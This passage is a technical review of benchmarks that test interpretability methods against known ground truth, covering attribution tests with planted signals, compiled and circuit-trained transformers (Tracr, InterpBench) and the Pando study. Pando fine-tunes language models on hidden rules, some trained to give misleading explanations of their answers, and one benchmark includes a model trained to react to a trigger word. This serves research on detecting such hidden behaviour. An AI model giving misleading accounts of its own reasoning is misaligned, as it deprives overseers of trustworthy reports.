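Velocity edits that combined four directions passed their controls, which included random edits and edits meant for a different target. The two discs each move in two dimensions, which gives four velocity components, so one direction per component might have been enough. Liu and Chen warn against that interpretation, partly because the effect of an edit quickly spreads through the rest of the network's state. Edits to position failed the controls. The network had trained on trajectories with altered velocities, so the successful edits don't show that a network trained only on ordinary motion could be steered as well.

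### One direction or many

A single averaged vector changes rotation in Walrus, while controlling motion in a video encoder took dozens of directions. Joseph and colleagues, who studied the encoder, suggest that the training data and objective determine which kind of representation a network learns. This is plausible, since Walrus receives velocities as numbers and the encoders receive pixels. But the two studies also differ in what they tried to control and how they measured it.

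An angle needs at least two dimensions, such as its sine and cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but would be far apart on a single line. The amount of rotation in a fluid needs only one dimension, since it just increases or decreases. The two studies also measured success differently. Fear and colleagues looked for a visible vortex of any size, while Joseph and colleagues measured the distance from an exact angle, so a crude intervention can pass the first test and fail the second.

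The number of dimensions found also depends on how they are counted. Suppose a network has two activations, $h_1 = s + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $s$ is the quantity of interest and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which is exactly $s$. Removing the probe's direction leaves the sum, $s + 2n$, from which a second probe can still partly recover $s$, so counting probes gives two dimensions. Another method removes the direction in which the average activations of high-$s$ and low-$s$ examples differ. That direction is $h_1$, and removing it leaves only $n$, so this method gives one dimension.

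The same argument applies to the encoders. For an angle described by its sine and cosine, removing two suitably chosen directions always stops a linear probe from recovering it on the data used to choose them. The count of 40 to 50 may therefore reflect repeated probing as much as the encoder. Steering results could differ in a similar way, because adding to $h_1$ imitates a real change in $s$, while moving along the probe's direction also changes $n$. Fear and colleagues steered with differences between averages, and Joseph and colleagues used probe directions.

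The difference in method is unlikely to fully explain the different results, since Joseph and colleagues also failed to steer with the ring-shaped pattern that direction-sensitive neurons form. But nobody has run both methods on both networks. Until someone does, a researcher who has tested single-vector steering only on Walrus can't infer much from a failure on another network. Single-vector steering would probably fail on V-JEPA 2, and the researcher might conclude that the encoder doesn't represent the direction of motion, although a linear probe can read it almost perfectly.

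## Planted signals: testing feature attribution

Feature attribution methods, which score the parts of a network's input, often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To learn which scores to trust, researchers plant a signal in the data so they know which inputs should score highly. This test is fair only if the network uses the planted signal and there is one right way to divide credit among the inputs.

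### Two functions with known formulas

Most methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of information and is often all zeros. Three common formulas for the score of input $i$ are

$$\text{gradient times input:}\quad a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\text{integrated gradients:}\quad a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

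$$\text{occlusion:}\quad a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

Gradient times input assumes that the slope stays the same from zero to $x$. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to $x$. Occlusion resets one input and records how much the output changes.

The function $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ outputs 7 at the point (2, 1) and 0 at a baseline of zero. Because the function is a sum of separate terms, the inputs contribute 4 and 3. Gradient times input returns 8 and 3 because it uses the slope of $x_1^2$ at the point, which is 4. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the baseline to the point. That slope rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so the method returns $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the first input and 3 for the second. Occlusion also returns 4 and 3.

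For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 6. Integrated gradients attributes 3 to each input. Occlusion attributes 6 to each, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

| Method | $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at (2, 1) | $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 4 and 3 (a coincidence: at (3, 1) it gives 6 and 3, not 9 and 3) | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 8 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
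| Integrated gradients | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Occlusion | 4 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Shapley value | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The Shapley value, which the popular SHAP methods approximate, adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. For the product, whichever input comes first adds nothing and the other adds 6, so each gets 3.

We can't determine which scores are true for the product function, even though we know its formula. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which attribution method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines contribution in its own way. One alternative is to score the two inputs as a pair. The quantity $f(2,3) - f(2,0) - f(0,3) + f(0,0)$ is 6, so the whole output comes from the interaction. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested methods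 of this kind on small networks they had trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. In one language, a string is valid only if its first two symbols match, so a good method should give that pair a high score. Some methods recovered the rules, but only with particular settings.

### Forcing the network to use the cue

Early benchmarks often planted a cue that the network did not need to use. In a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal, and its creators expected a correct explanation to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on this dataset and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. A method that correctly highlighted the animal could therefore have failed the test.

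Zhou and colleagues fixed this by making the original content uninformative. They took photographs of two bird species, gave each photograph a random label, and then altered only those labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring one area. In general, if each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$, a network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, which is no better than chance when $r = 0.5$.

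They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The researchers expected a share close to 100%. SHAP, the best of the five methods, averaged 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The researchers also scored the same regions in unaltered photographs, because a network can legitimately use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

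Expecting 100% of the attribution to fall inside the altered area is fair for a watermark but less so for a change in brightness. To decide whether one area is unusually bright, a network may have to compare it with the rest of the photograph. The pixels outside the area would then matter too, even though they carry no information about the label on their own.

A second experiment used beer reviews with random labels. Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network's accuracy exceeded 97%, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights set how much each word counts in the final summary, and researchers sometimes read such weights as attributions. They gave the articles 8.6% of the total, only slightly more than the articles' 7.9% share of the words. This may be because an earlier layer had already mixed information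 from neighbouring words, so the network could get information about an article by attending to the word next to it.

### Rules that involve several objects

Zhou and colleagues planted one cue at a time. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark with more complicated rules. Its small black images can contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers labelled each combination according to a rule, trained a network, and tested it on new images of every combination. Testing every combination is stricter than checking overall accuracy, because a network that had learned a shortcut would probably fail on at least one.

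A method passed if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. For the two rules that involve a single object, most of the ten leading methods passed on average, although the plain gradient did not. For the five rules that involve several objects, most averages fell below half. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from the maps.

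However, knowing the network's rule isn't always enough to determine which objects are relevant. Under one of the rules, an image with the large box is labeled 1 if the small box is also there and 0 if it isn't. Without the large box, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A. Suppose an image contains both boxes and a B. SMERF counts both boxes as relevant, because the rule refers to them. But removing the large box leaves the label at 1, because the label then depends on the letter. Occlusion would correctly give the large box a score of zero, and SMERF would count that as a mistake.

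### Known contributions in synthetic climate data

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, avoided interactions altogether and could therefore check the exact size of each score. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, with 458 locations and realistic correlations between them. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate functions, one for each location:

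$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ consists of several straight segments and equals zero when the temperature is average. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of location $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$.

The network predicted $y$ with an R-squared just above 0.99. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions, while the plain gradient's was almost zero. The plain gradient's correlation is low because it measures a location's slope rather than its contribution, not because the method is faulty. A location with a slope of 2 contributes positively when it is warmer than average and negatively when it is colder, but its gradient is 2 in both cases.

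The benchmark exposed a fault in one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the layers. This version gave every location the same sign as the prediction, so it couldn't distinguish locations that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

Mamalakis and colleagues say that comparing a network's explanation with the truth is fair only if the network is close to perfect, and that some discrepancy always remains. When they explained a linear regression with an R-squared of 0.65, the explanation's correlation with the truth averaged only about 0.55. Gradient times input is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, so the entire shortfall came from the model.

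The network's shortfall could have the same cause, despite its high accuracy. Temperatures at neighbouring locations are correlated, so a network can shift some of the contribution from one location to the next with little effect on its predictions. Three different methods scored similarly, which fits this explanation. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up for networks that process images, used the same safeguard, a network with more than 99% accuracy.

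### Building the network to match the data

The rankings from these early benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still hard to separate a method's errors from the network's. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) call this the blame problem in *XAI-Units*. They addressed it by setting the weights of small networks by hand so that each network computes a chosen function exactly. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores on four of their tests, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

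| Test | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| An input matters when it is zero | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.218 |

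The hand-built networks remove one source of error, but the scores still depend on how Lee and colleagues defined the truth. In the third test, suppose salary has a weight of 1 in a credit score for young clients and 3 for old ones, so an old client with a salary of 2 scores 6. XAI-Units removes salary first and then age, which attributes 6 to salary and 0 to age. Removing age first would attribute 4 to age and 2 to salary. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving 4 to salary and 2 to age, so Shapley sampling has an error on this test even when it works exactly as intended. In the cancellation test, XAI-Units removes the inputs in the opposite order.

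The fourth test has a different problem. Lee and colleagues say that a good method should give a nonzero score to an input that is zero but important, such as a heart rate of zero when predicting a patient's condition. But their formula defines the true score as the change in output when the input is reset to zero, so an input that is already zero always has a true score of zero. Integrated gradients gets a perfect result on the hand-built network by giving no credit to the inputs the test is about.

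Hand-built networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that affect the methods. On the cancellation test, integrated gradients did much worse on the hand-built network (0.175) than on the trained one (0.060). Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network cuts off the gradient completely when two inputs conflict, while a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons. On the third test, integrated gradients did better on the hand-built network. Age is always 0 or 1 in the data, but integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where the two networks could behave quite differently.

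The exact answers also exposed a software problem. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline, should have had no error on one test, but its average error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. After they corrected it, the error fell to zero. This kind of check is useful even without an agreed definition of a contribution.

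The collection also includes image tests and a small language model trained to react to a trigger word. On images whose background gave no clue to the class, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the object. When the background gave a clue, the share was about 50%, which could well be correct because the network had learned to use the background.

### Measuring the truth on the trained network

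Several 2026 benchmarks still treat the location of the signal in the data as the ground truth. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that plants signals in known windows of a time series. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy picture-book backgrounds and assumes that the network uses the shape, because the background doesn't predict the class. That assumption is reasonable, but the benchmark also expects the attribution method to highlight the entire shape, and a network might tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner.

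Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish what is true of the data from what is true of the network, and measure the second directly. They remove one component of an input, such as the wings of a computer-generated bird, and record how much the trained network's output changes. The training data include birds with missing parts, so these inputs are not unusual for the network. The test works even when the network is inaccurate, as with their time-series classifier, which had an F1 of only 0.63, because the researchers measure what the network responds to.

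Nine methods were tested on bird silhouettes, time series made from the birds' outlines, and a table with three inputs. The main score is the overlap between each method's map and the true map, where 1 means they are identical.

| Data | Best method | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
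| Table | Gradient, 0.980 | Integrated gradients, 0.642; LIME, 0.560 |

RISE hides random parts of the input, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs. A second measure on the silhouettes was whether relevant pixels tend to score higher than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 as chance. LIME scored 0.932 and integrated gradients only 0.510, which reverses their order. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't identify the right part of the bird.

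The gradient's score of 0.980 on the table can't be compared directly with the near-zero correlation in the climate benchmark, because the two studies tested different things. For the table, "removing" an input means lowering it by one of 100 small steps. The resulting change in output is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by the size of the step, so the gradient was bound to do well. Integrated gradients measures an input's contribution relative to zero, which is a different quantity.

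The choice of ground truth can also favour the method a paper proposes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a variation on gradient times input and tests it on synthetic tabular data. For the linear data, the true contributions follow from a formula. For the other data, the benchmark estimates the slope of the true function and multiplies it by the input, so its ground truth is itself gradient times input. The correct scores for $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at (2, 1) would then be 8 and 3, and integrated gradients, which gives 4 and 3 from a baseline of zero, would be marked wrong.

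### Equations and weather forecasts

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give each family of methods its own reference. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a much-simplified model of convection whose behaviour is chaotic:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

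The equations determine how a small change in the starting state affects the state 0.25 time units later. Higgs and colleagues computed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients using derivatives from the equations instead of the network's. This gave them three references that don't depend on the network.

The size of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. With a reference from another family, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. A researcher who used a single reference for every method would have concluded that most of them fail.

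The network's forecasts had an R-squared of 0.9999, but its explanations were better in some regions than in others. The Lorenz system circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Forecasts were most accurate on the lobes, where small errors grow slowly, but for most methods the scores also differed most from the references there. Higgs and colleagues conclude that an accurate forecast doesn't show that the network has learned the right dynamics. Their measure of disagreement may exaggerate the pattern because it compares only the relative sizes of the scores. Where the true sensitivities are small, a small absolute error changes these proportions more.

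Software computes a network's plain gradient exactly, so any difference between that gradient and the reference comes from the network. Testing the plain gradient therefore tests what the network has learned.

The same comparison is possible for real weather models, although nobody has exact equations for the atmosphere. Conventional forecasting systems often come with an adjoint, a program that calculates how a forecast depends on each part of the starting state. Higgs and colleagues review several comparisons. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model and a conventional adjoint both identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main cause of the storm's intensification. However, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of GraphCast, a widely studied AI weather model, overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten and lacked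 the upstream pattern that physics predicts.

Other studies have checked gradients against weather data. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast's gradients to correct the starting state of its forecasts, which reduced the errors after ten days by 86%. This shows that the gradients are useful for improving GraphCast's forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the original starting state was wrong, because a correction chosen to reduce one network's errors may also compensate for that network's faults. Laloyaux and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how much each type of observation affected the forecast error of GraphDOP, a network that learns directly from weather observations without a physical model. The resulting rankings seemed sensible, but the researchers had to rely on expert judgement because they had no independent measurement of the true ranking.

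## Networks built or trained to contain a known rule

The hand-built networks in XAI-Units each compute one short formula. They are suitable for testing attribution, but they have little internal structure for probing or circuit analysis to describe. A transformer that carries out a program in several steps would be a harder test. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that produces such transformers from written code.

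### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr takes programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. This program calculates, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages `is_x` over the selected positions. The sequence "xacx" gives:

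| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the first line into an MLP because that line treats each symbol separately. It turns the other two into an attention head because they combine information from different positions. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the activations. This network has 14 activations per position: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`.

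A researcher therefore knows both the correct value of `is_x` and where the network computes it. A linear probe would recover `is_x` perfectly from the network's input, because one input dimension is 1 whenever the symbol is "x". Someone without the program might conclude that the network has already computed `is_x` at the input, although it does so only in the MLP. A researcher whose ground truth was only a board position or a physical law could not detect this mistake.

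The resulting network is very unnatural. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable lines up with particular activations, so a researcher can read the variable directly from them. The network also lacks the normalisation layers that rescale activations in ordinary transformers. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool could exploit these peculiarities, and that other tools might depend on properties that only ordinary networks have.

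"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes an attempt to make compiled networks more natural by training one matrix that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The network that counts "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number, so the compiler's labels were no longer correct.

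### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement RASP programs. They trained all the weights in each network but forced it to use a chosen circuit. For each program, they assigned the steps to particular attention heads and MLPs and left the other components unassigned.

The training works by activation patching. Take the program above and the inputs "xacx" and "aacx". If we run the program on "xacx" but substitute the second input's values of `is_x`, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. The researchers make the same substitution in the network, replacing the activations of the component assigned to `is_x`, and train it to give the same output. In general, let $P$ be the program, $N$ the network, $b$ the original input and $s$ the second one:

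$$L_{\text{circuit}} = \text{loss}\big(P(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\, C_V \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \text{loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $C_V$ is the component assigned to variable $V$, $U$ is an unassigned component, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The first term makes the assigned components behave like the program's variables. The second term penalises the network if patching an unassigned component changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues added this term to an existing method; without it, unassigned components still affected the output. A third term rewards correct answers when nothing is patched.

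InterpBench's weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues also pruned all three kinds of network with the same circuit-discovery method and compared how accuracy fell. Across five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks averaged 0.80 for InterpBench and 0.57 for Tracr. These comparisons can't show that an ordinary network would organise the computation the way an InterpBench network does.

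The mechanism is also known in less detail than Tracr's. The researchers know which head carries a variable but not how the head computes it, because the training does not constrain the head's internal parts.

The circuit can fail a standard test even at the level of whole components. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside each circuit with its average activations. Accuracy stayed at 100% on two of the 16 tasks they evaluated, but it fell to zero on the task of counting "x", where answers counted as correct if they were within 0.05. Accuracy on that task reached 84% only at a tolerance of 0.25, which is very loose for a fraction between 0 and 1.

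The training had patched unassigned components one at a time, so it did not guarantee how the network would behave when all of them were replaced at once. For later networks, the researchers patched random groups of unassigned components together, which also makes some of them less likely to act as backups for others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. The InterpBench result suggests that a correct circuit can also fail such tests because of how researchers disable the rest of the network.

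### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Earlier comparisons of circuit-discovery methods mostly used circuits that researchers had found by hand. The best-known circuit, in the early language model GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it, which makes the circuit a doubtful standard for judging other methods.

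With InterpBench, they could use AUROC to score how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. They tested five methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, removing connections whose removal has little effect.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep while preserving the output, with one version for components and another for connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
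- EAP with integrated gradients averages those gradients over a path.

ACDC performed best overall. The table shows the probability that its score on a randomly chosen task exceeds another method's score on a randomly chosen task, where 50% means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|
| EAP | 91% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 56% |
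| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% |

The difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. The difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on connections was significant, but 54% is too close to 50% to matter much in practice. The clearest findings are the poor results for plain EAP and for subnetwork probing on whole components. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and probing whole components.

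The training may explain part of this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks and suggest that this is because they trained them until they passed the patching tests on all validation examples. EAP estimates the effect of changing a connection's signal from $m$ to $m'$ as

$$(m' - m)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

Suppose $L$ is the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and patching moves $m$ from 10 to −10. The probability falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But the slope at 10 is only about 0.000045, so EAP predicts a change of less than 0.001. Integrated gradients includes the steep part of the curve, so it captures nearly the whole change. EAP would be more accurate on a network with less extreme outputs.

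ACDC may have an advantage on these networks because it judges connections by intervening on them, and the networks were trained so that only interventions on the assigned components affect the output. Ordinary networks aren't divided this cleanly, so ACDC's lead might be smaller on them.

A method that learns from the benchmark could benefit even more. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits, using 25 InterpBench-style cases labelled with their correct circuits. Its median AUROC on 16 unseen cases was 0.946. But every case came from the same forced training, so the network could have learned what that training does to unassigned components. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks trained this way. They also adapted a method that fits each case separately, without seeing the correct circuits. It reached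 0.950, so a high score doesn't require learning from other cases.

InterpBench is of limited use for evaluating sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out because each network performs one small task and has too few features. Synthetic activations, such as those in SynthSAEBench, can partly fill this gap.

### A hidden rule in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model, to answer yes-or-no questions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from a description with ten fields, such as brand, horsepower and price. The other scenarios concern choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

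Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A two-field rule might be:

| Condition | Under $50,000 | $50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | No |
| New | No | Yes |

The rule makes little sense for a buyer because the researchers chose the answers at random, requiring 40% to 60% of them to be "yes". Since they also split each field roughly in half, any two-field rule that depends on both fields must have this crossed pattern. Neither condition nor price alone predicts the answer, so the rule is easy to miss in a handful of examples.

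The researchers also trained a third of the copies to explain their rule truthfully when they answered, as in "yes, because the car is used and costs under $50,000". Another third learned to give a misleading explanation based on fields the rule did not use, such as colour and horsepower. The rest learned to answer only yes or no.

This control matters because a model may simply disclose its rule when someone asks. A researcher who uses an internal method and finds the rule might then credit the method with something that a question would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues express the point as a bound on the accuracy that an internal method can add:

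$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;\, W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ is the set of example answers, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the method's output. $I$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X$, $D$ and $V$. If the examples and the explanation already determine the answer to $X$, $I$ is zero and no internal method can help predict it.

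### What the internal methods added

For each model, Zhong and colleagues took 100 inputs and gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, the answers to ten. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule based on these examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90. In each condition, GPT-5.1 also received at most one other source of information about the same ten inputs. One source was the tested model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

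The internal methods included gradients, summed over the words of each field, and RelP, which modifies the gradient calculation with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens converts each layer's activations into the words they would predict if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing builds a graph of learned features that leads from the input to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

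| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal method. Otherwise, gradient-based attribution added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so most of the differences among the last three rows are too small to interpret.

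The gain from gradients depended on how much other information GPT-5.1 had. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone was about 10 points where the explanations were absent or misleading. The lead was small for four-field rules (60.8% against 57.2%), although RelP still helped to find the right fields. A four-field tree has 15 decision points and 16 possible endings, so ten examples can't cover them all even if GPT-5.1 knows which fields matter.

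One baseline was a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes. It reached 77.1% without explanation training and 78.5% with misleading explanations, close to the gradient methods, without access to the model's internals. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that the rules were trees, which GPT-5.1 was not told. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the ten examples, so some of the improvement with gradients might have been possible without internal access.

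Gradients identified which fields mattered better than the vote did. Without explanation training, the F1 for identifying these fields was 78.4% with RelP and 73.6% with plain gradients, compared with 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 given only the examples.

### Why gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of the methods show how the model represents the task, whereas gradients show what affects its decision. For example, a model that reads about a BMW will represent the brand whether or not its rule depends on the brand.

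To test this, they turned several methods' outputs into a score for each field and measured what explained the variation in the scores. If a method tracks the decision, its scores should depend on whether a field is part of the rule. If it tracks the task, they should depend on which field it is, regardless of the rule. The table covers the five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models.

| Method | Variance explained by which field it is | Further variance explained by whether it is in the rule |
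|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features selected by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

One model's rule was to buy any used car, so only the car's condition mattered. For a used BMW, RelP scored condition highest, at 7.85, then price, at 6.82. One SAE method listed features for the BMW brand and for car models alongside features for condition, without indicating that condition alone determined the answer.

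The account fits the logit lens well, but the SAE results have another possible explanation. The researchers scored a field by adding up the SAE features whose written descriptions mention it. When they selected features by gradient, the descriptions hardly ever mentioned any of the fields, so the score was almost always zero. The score would have missed a relevant feature with a poor description. The SAEs also came from the model before fine-tuning and might lack directions that fine-tuning created. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data didn't help, but the researchers did not train new SAEs. The analysis does not cover circuit tracing, so that method's failure remains unexplained.

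Presenting the tools poorly could also have hidden useful information, so the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for a better way to use them. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, including several with SAE features and attention weights. The best variant still relied on RelP's scores and was only 1 or 2 points more accurate than RelP.

Pando's design suits gradients because every relevant field appears in the input as a few words, so a method that scores words can identify those fields directly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions may depend on properties that the input expresses only indirectly. For example, if a model refused cars that seemed unsafe, its reason might not correspond to any single field.

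### Certainty and realism

Zhong and colleagues know the rule that each model learned, but they don't claim that the model stores it as a tree. For the two-field rule above, a model could check condition and then price, or it could compute both comparisons at once and combine them. Both procedures use the same fields and give the same answers. The learned behaviour is also slightly imperfect, since the researchers kept every model that was more than 95% accurate. Pando therefore provides ground truth about the rule and the relevant fields, but not about the mechanism.

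| Design | What researchers know | What is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Every weight and what each variable means | Weights set by a compiler, mostly zero |
| InterpBench | Which heads and MLPs carry each step | Small networks, one task each, with a circuit enforced in training |
| Pando | Which fields and thresholds determine the answer | Random rules over fields named in the input |

The trade-off affects what a low score means. If a circuit-discovery method misses part of a Tracr program, the network certainly contained that part, but the method may have failed because the network's weights are strange. Pando's networks are much more like the ones researchers care about, but if an SAE reveals nothing about a Pando rule, nobody knows which internal features it should have found.

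Plain gradients did badly at finding circuits in InterpBench and fairly well at finding fields in Pando. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and InterpBench's training flattened the gradients. But a researcher who had used only one benchmark could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about gradients.

Applying InterpBench's training to Pando could make its results more certain. Researchers could force a chosen part of the language model to carry the answer to "is the price under $50,000?" and then check whether SAEs and circuit tracing find it there. A failure would be much easier to interpret because they would know what the method had missed. But they would first have to show that the forced training had not flattened the model's gradients or introduced other peculiarities.

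## Whether results carry over to language models

Pando tests methods inside a real language model, but only on rules that researchers planted there. Most of the other tests with known answers used networks that never processed ordinary text. A result from such a network transfers if it recurs when researchers use the same method on a language model. What has to recur depends on the kind of result:

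- A ranking transfers if the methods that score best against ground truth also score best on language models.
- A failure transfers if a method that breaks down in a measurable domain breaks down in the same way on language models.
- An effect size transfers if the amounts are similar, for example if doubling a steering strength doubles the effect in both cases.

For rankings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks, and none of the $n$ methods tie, it is

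$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is little help in predicting the other.

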